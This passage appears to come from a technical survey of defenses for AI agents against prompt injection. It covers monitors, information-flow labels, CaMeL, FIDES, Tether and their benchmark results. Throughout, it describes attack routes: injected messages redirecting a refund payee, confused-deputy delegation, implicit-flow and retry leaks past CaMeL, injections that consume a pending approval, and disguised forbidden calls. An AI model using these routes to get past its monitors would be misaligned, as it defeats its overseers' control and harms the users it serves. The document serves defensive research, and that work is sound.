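On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that agents read, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When Hempel and colleagues refused every effect that the policy would have deferred, completion fell to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. AgentDojo only simulates its tools, so these tests replaced the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter that read tool calls. The results therefore measure how well Kairos decides, but provide little evidence about whether every effect reaches it.

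### Tether

*Tether*, published in November 2026 by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, combines held effects with a policy engine written in Lean. In its main example, an agent has a sensitive inventory file and a harmless report. The agent uploads the report, overwrites the report with the inventory, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command's text can't allow the first and block the second.

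Tether's policy state therefore records three things:

- a label for each file and network address, such as Public or Sensitive
- a label for the agent's context, at least as restrictive as anything the agent has read
- the agent's privilege level, which is either user or administrator

Eleven abstract actions update this state. `copy` gives the destination file the source's label. `read` raises the context's label to at least the file's, and `write` raises the file's label to at least the context's, because the agent may be writing down something it has read. In the example, the copy makes the report Sensitive, and a rule that allows only Public files to leave then blocks the upload. The rule would also block the upload if the inventory were first copied through ten temporary files, because each copy passes on the label.

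To find out which actions a command performs, Tether runs it on a disposable file layer based on `try`. A tracer records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, and a proxy holds its network traffic. Code then translates these events into actions:

| What a process does | Abstract action |
|---|---|
| Reads one file, then writes to another | `copy` |
| Reads several files, then writes to another | `concatenate` |
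| Writes to a file without having read any | `write` |
| Reads a file, then prints output for the agent | `read` |
| Reads a file, then sends data over the network | `uploadNet` |

The translation over-approximates, so a process that reads one file and then writes unrelated data to another counts as copying. Tether decides on each network request as it comes up and applies the file changes only if the policy allows every action.

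The Lean proofs cover only part of this system:

| Part | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|
| Policy language (for example, a refused action never changes the policy state) | Proof |
| Seven properties of the policy used in the experiments (for example, Secret data never enters the agent's context) | Proof, for action sequences of any length |
| Translation of system calls into actions | Testing |
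| Operating system, tracer, file layer and proxy | Assumption |
| Labels on files and addresses | Judgment of whoever sets up the task |

A language model helped write the proofs of the seven properties, which is harmless because Lean checks them. The translation is the weaker part. If it misses a copy, the policy state is wrong and the engine may correctly apply its rules to the wrong labels. To find such gaps, the researchers generated chains of file operations with known results, ran them in randomly chosen ways, and compared the labels. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to defeat the system on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as they fixed the gaps it found. None of those gaps contradicted the proofs, which cover only what happens after the translation. Each task ran for up to 15 rounds, so even if all 150 rounds were independent tests, zero successes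 would give a 95% upper bound of 2% on the success rate per round.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of the 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews the agent's actions, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and blocked 9.7% of the harmless ones. With Tether's policy in its instructions, Auto Mode caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and blocked 3.5% of the harmless ones, fewer than Tether did. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 were for edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which some users would want to stop anyway.

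Tether's 100% detection rate applies only to runs in which it can trace and model every action. The rate doesn't cover background processes or database queries, although Tether can block both outright. It also doesn't cover harm in the content of a permitted edit, such as a malicious change to code the agent is supposed to work on. The researchers refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks. Recorded runs also can't show what an agent would do after being blocked.

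Tether couldn't apply rule R to a command, because none of its 11 actions includes an amount of money. But it could forbid all commands from contacting the payment service, leaving `issue_refund` as the only way to pay.

### When the tool's answer is wrong

Information also enters through the boundary, so a monitor that checks every call can still make a bad decision if a tool has returned a bad result. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) therefore defines a monitor that rules on every request and on every read from an untrusted source.

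Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, study results that look valid but are slightly wrong. In their example, an agent receives a risk score of 0.46, labeled as coming from a credit check, and proposes to approve a transaction. The policy accepts scores up to 0.60 from a credit check, but only up to 0.52 from a sanctions screen. Suppose the label may be out of date and the true score may be up to 0.10 higher:

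| What is wrong | Worst case | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 0.56, limit 0.60 | yes |
| Only the label | 0.46, limit 0.52 | yes |
| Both | 0.56, limit 0.52 | no |

Checking for each error separately would approve the transaction, even though the policy may forbid it. The same happens with any score above 0.42 and up to 0.50. CAGE instead tests the worst score for every label that one mistake could have produced, and sends the case to a person unless all pass.

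If the policy is code made of simple linear comparisons, this guarantee covers the policy itself. If the company has only past decisions to learn from, it covers a model trained on them, which may have learned the wrong rule. The exact version cleared 57% of decisions without human review in a dataset of card transactions and 46% in a dataset of system measurements. The data also has to be fresh, since the drift for transactions on the same card exceeded 0.10 after about 10 seconds. Delattre and colleagues haven't measured how often such errors occur in deployed agents, and their guarantee covers one decision at a time.

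This approach suits noisy scores better than approvals. If a "yes" from staff might belong to a different order, CAGE's method would refuse every large refund, because its order might not have been approved. The shop should attach each answer to its order number instead.

### Delegating to another agent

Suppose the shop has a chat agent that can look up orders and send replies, and a finance agent that can also pay small refunds. If the monitor checks only the permissions of the agent making the call, the chat agent can get refunds paid by asking the finance agent. Security researchers would call the finance agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its own permissions on someone else's behalf.

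The remedy is to limit a delegated task to permissions that both agents have. When the finance agent works for the chat agent, it can then look up orders but not pay. If no delegation adds a permission, the last agent in a chain of any length has only permissions that the first agent also had. A solver can check each delegation with the same containment query it uses for Cedar policies.

Ordinary code has to keep track of who delegated the task, because a model might misreport it. Agents also have to share any limit on total use. If two helpers each receive their own copy of a $2,000 daily allowance, together they can pay out $4,000 a day. Labels also have to follow data from one agent to another, which *Tether* leaves to future work. If a helper started with a clean context label, an agent could send it sensitive data in a message and the data would lose its label.

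A fixed procedure can safely have more permissions than its caller. The `request_refund` tool described earlier issues refunds that the chat agent can't issue itself, but its code always sends amounts above $100 to staff. If an agent's model decides whether to consult staff, that check isn't guaranteed.

The least restricted tool determines what the shop can guarantee about the whole assistant:

| Tool type | Example | What a monitor can guarantee | Rule R |
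|---|---|---|---|
| Known effect | `issue_refund(order, amount)` | Rules about arguments and the order of calls | The monitor can enforce it before payment |
| Known scope only | A script in a sandbox with a list of permitted files and addresses | No effects outside the list | Holds if the script can't reach the payment service, or if the service accepts only requests from the monitor |
| Neither | A command line with the user's full permissions | A limit on the number of commands, but nothing about their effects | No guarantee, unless the payment service accepts only requests from the monitor and commands can't obtain its key or alter it |

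## Protecting control flow from untrusted data

Tools also return text, and a language model may treat that text as an instruction. Suppose `issue_refund` takes a third argument, the account to pay, and a message about order 1042 contains a request to send the money to a different account. The assistant looks up the order, staff approve a $250 refund, and the assistant pays the account named in the message. The policy permits every call, the calls come in the right order, and rule R holds, even though the text of the message determined who got the money.

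This is prompt injection, in which text the model should only read changes what it does. The list of calls doesn't reveal the problem, because the assistant would have made the same calls if the order's record had listed that account all along.

### Comparing two runs

Noninterference is the requirement that untrusted data can't affect certain protected choices. A system meets it if any two runs with the same trusted inputs, such as order records and staff answers, produce the same protected choices, whatever untrusted messages they receive.

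The shop can't protect every choice, because the message has to determine which order the assistant looks up. But the shop could protect the payee for each order, so that if both runs refund order 1042, they pay the same account.

We can check rule R one run at a time, but noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, so a counterexample to it consists of two traces. For example, whether a payment to a particular account violates noninterference depends on what the system would have done with a different message.

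The over-approximation theorem doesn't help either. Suppose an abstract graph of the refund loop allows a payment to any account, whatever the message says. The set of possible payees is then the same for every message, so the graph appears to pass, but the real program may still pay whichever account the message names.

Two runs of a model with the same message can differ by chance, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) compares probabilities. Roughly, changing the untrusted text must not change the probability of any protected result, except by affecting whether the program finishes.

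### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control checks a single run instead of comparing two. Each value carries a label, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything computed from an untrusted value becomes untrusted too. If a program branches on an untrusted value, whatever it sets inside the branch is also untrusted. Before `issue_refund` runs, code checks the payee's label. If the labels account for every influence, a payee labeled "trusted" can't depend on the untrusted message.

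Labels can also protect secrets, as in Tether. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that list who may read a document. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.

Language models make labels much less precise. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the safe choice is to treat the output as untrusted if anything in the input was. Once the assistant has read a customer's message, every call it proposes is untrusted. Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce task completion on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden attacks used to test Kairos. An ordinary agent loop with GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without label checks and 37.5% with them.

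### Separating the planner from the reader

One way to avoid this loss is to have the model write its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that an attacker's text can't add a call to the plan. This stops many attacks without any labels. Garby and colleagues examined 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack in AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed a call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include.

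A fixed plan can still let untrusted text control the agent's actions. In one task, the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a loop that could run any tool named in the file, which let an attacker who controlled the file choose the tool calls.

Most plans also need some information from the untrusted text. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which uses two models, a planner and a reader. The planner chooses the tool calls without receiving the text. The reader processes the text but has no tools, and can only return a value, which the program stores in a variable. The planner refers to the variable by name without receiving its contents.

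In the refund example, the reader might extract an account number from the message and the plan might pass it to `issue_refund`. The attacker can't add a call but can still choose the account. To prevent this, the program also has to check where the arguments came from.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which combines a fixed plan, a separate reader and labels. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the planner writes a program in restricted Python, and an interpreter runs it and labels each value with its source and who may read it. A policy function checks these labels before each tool call. The shop's policy could accept a payee from the order's record and refuse one from the message.

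In the original evaluation, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. People often describe CaMeL's security as provable, but Garby and colleagues point out that it has no theorem showing that its labels catch every influence. They found a way for secrets to escape. In a simplified version of their example, a plan does the following:

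1. Set `rich` to true.
2. If the account balance is low, change `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, send an email.

The email reveals that the balance is high, but the check allows it. When the balance is high, the program skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` never gets a "secret" label. They also found that CaMeL's retry loop lies outside the tracked code, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

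Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on an interpreter written in Lean, and proved noninterference for every program the interpreter can run. They compared Randori with CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary task runs (37.5%), about half as many as with the policies off. Randori completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded.

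Both of those attacks targeted a task in which the user asks the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a file. The task requires what Garby and colleagues call endorsement, where a Randori plan explicitly marks untrusted data as trusted. The attacker replaced the file, and the agent followed the new instructions. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the plan had already marked the file's contents as trusted.

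*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that tool descriptions must specify the format of the results, because CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argued that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to analyze in advance. CaMeLoT, the plan checker from Nikolaou and colleagues, partly addresses this problem by analyzing only the restricted language. One of its rules forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source.

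*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of the defenses tested, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, another defense, let through 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only about 40 cases, so the two defenses may differ by just two successful attacks.

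### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the agent loop. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can then choose its next call without the data influencing it. For example, it can send a colleague the contents of three emails without reading them. A policy can require the choice of tool and the recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the message body.

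If the model needs information from the data, it can send a question to a second model that has no tools. FIDES can restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, and record the type in the label. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer influence a tool call where it would reject free text. This limits how much an attacker can control, but one bit may be enough. If the answer to "Is the kettle broken?" decides whether the shop pays $250, an attacker can trigger the payment by changing that answer.

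Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, though without the restricted answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| System | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop, no label checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

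The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary loop without checks, and none against either system with checks. They labeled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so this result doesn't measure how well developers would label their own data. With the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the model could still retrieve the hidden data. None succeeded against a simpler version that never showed the data to the model, but without checks that version completed fewer tasks than FIDES. Using a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the lost tasks, raising FIDES's completion rate on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

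The proof for FIDES covers explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy rules out copying secret data to a public place, but an observer may still learn something by seeing which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues chose it because they thought full noninterference would block too much useful work.

Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature in May 2026. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework treats a tool's output as trusted and public unless the developer labels it. If the shop's programmer forgets to label the tool that fetches customer messages, the checks will treat an attacker's text as trusted. The framework can also request human approval for a blocked call. For a refund, the request would need to show the payee, or staff might approve a payment to the wrong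 account.

### Judging an agent by what injection adds

Noninterference can also be too strict about secrets. Suppose Alice's calendar assistant shares her free times with anyone who requests a meeting. Its replies depend on her private calendar, so it violates noninterference even though it is working as intended.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, published in November 2026, instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if any attacker who can tell two possible values of Alice's data apart by attacking it could also tell them apart by sending some message to the reference agent.

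The agent still passes if an injected instruction makes it send Alice's free times, because an ordinary meeting request would have revealed them too, but it fails if the instruction makes it add a password reset code.

The paper proves results for 25 small example agents in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. These are some of them:

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Disable sending before the first untrusted read | Secure |
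| Disable sending after the first untrusted read | Leaks |
| Require approval to use the sending tool | Leaks, because an injected message can use the approval first |
| Require approval of the exact message | Secure if the attacker sees only the messages, but leaks through their timing |
| Separate reader, no labels | Leaks |
| Separate reader, labels checked before sending | Secure if refusals are hidden, but also blocks the honest reply |
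| Same, but the plan branches on the reader's answer | Leaks |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | Leaks unless the model complies |

The branching example models CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which labels values according to the conditions that led to them. The paper leaves this mode for future work.

A more general theorem covers every plan. The agent is relatively secure if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently disables every tool that an injected instruction could call. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction makes only one call, that the attacker can't see refusals or timing, and that neither secrets nor the monitor's answers affect when the model follows an injected instruction.

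The definition permits some serious leaks. Suppose a service lets anyone guess a PIN and replies "right" or "wrong". For any two PINs, some guess gets different replies, so an injection that reveals the whole PIN still counts as relatively secure. The paper gives a stricter definition that rejects this case.

Relative security also covers only leaks, so it doesn't address the changed payee. It doesn't apply to the refund loop either. The model chooses every call there, so the reference agent has no plan to follow.

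### Assuming that the model will obey the attacker

Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests assuming that an attacker can make an agent do anything a user could ask it to do. Aljumaily and colleagues tested defenses under this assumption in November 2026. They ran 156 attacks on each combination of defense and model, using 13 tasks and two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their strictest monitor restricted where confidential data could go and allowed only the actions that the user's request authorized.

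| Defense | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks that succeeded, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marked text and a model that detects attacks | 10% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% |
| Strictest monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% |

With the strictest monitor, the smaller model still proposed the attacker's call in 64% of runs, but only 2 of 156 attacks succeeded. The larger model proposed it in 84% of runs, and 12 of 156 attacks succeeded. All 14 successful attacks involved the same task, in which the agent had permission to write a pressure report and the attacker's text made it write a false one. The monitor could check where the agent wrote the report but not whether it was true. If the attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, each task had 12, so every attack on this task succeeded with the larger model.

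The near-zero results on the other tasks are partly due to the study's design, because the monitor's permissions matched the rules the researchers used to judge whether an attack had succeeded. With the larger model, the attack detector did better than the monitor without reducing the number of tasks completed. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so the study doesn't show how well the detector would work against someone who kept adjusting the text to get past it. Such rewording doesn't expand the actions that the monitor permits.

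The monitor still needs careful programming. In a separate test of 33 ways to disguise a forbidden call, a list of allowed tools let through 27, simple argument checks let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and the strictest monitor let through 1.

### When the next step depends on the text

Some tasks can't have a fully fixed plan. If a user asks an agent to read an email and do what it requests, the next step depends on the email. Costa and colleagues put about 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks in this category, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. This helps explain why strict policies reduce performance so much on banking tasks.

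A plan can include branches for the kinds of message its author expects, such as refund requests and complaints. An attacker can choose which branch runs but can't add one, so every branch has to be acceptable even if an attacker selects it. If a message doesn't fit any branch, either a person handles it or the model plans again after reading it, which lets the message influence the new plan.

The shop can avoid most of this problem by protecting only the payee. If `issue_refund` has no account argument and always pays the card in the order's record, the customer's message can influence which order the assistant looks up and how it replies, but not which account gets the money for a given order. This works even in the open loop, as long as no tool lets the assistant change the card on record. A customer whose card has expired would have to ask staff to update it after an identity check.
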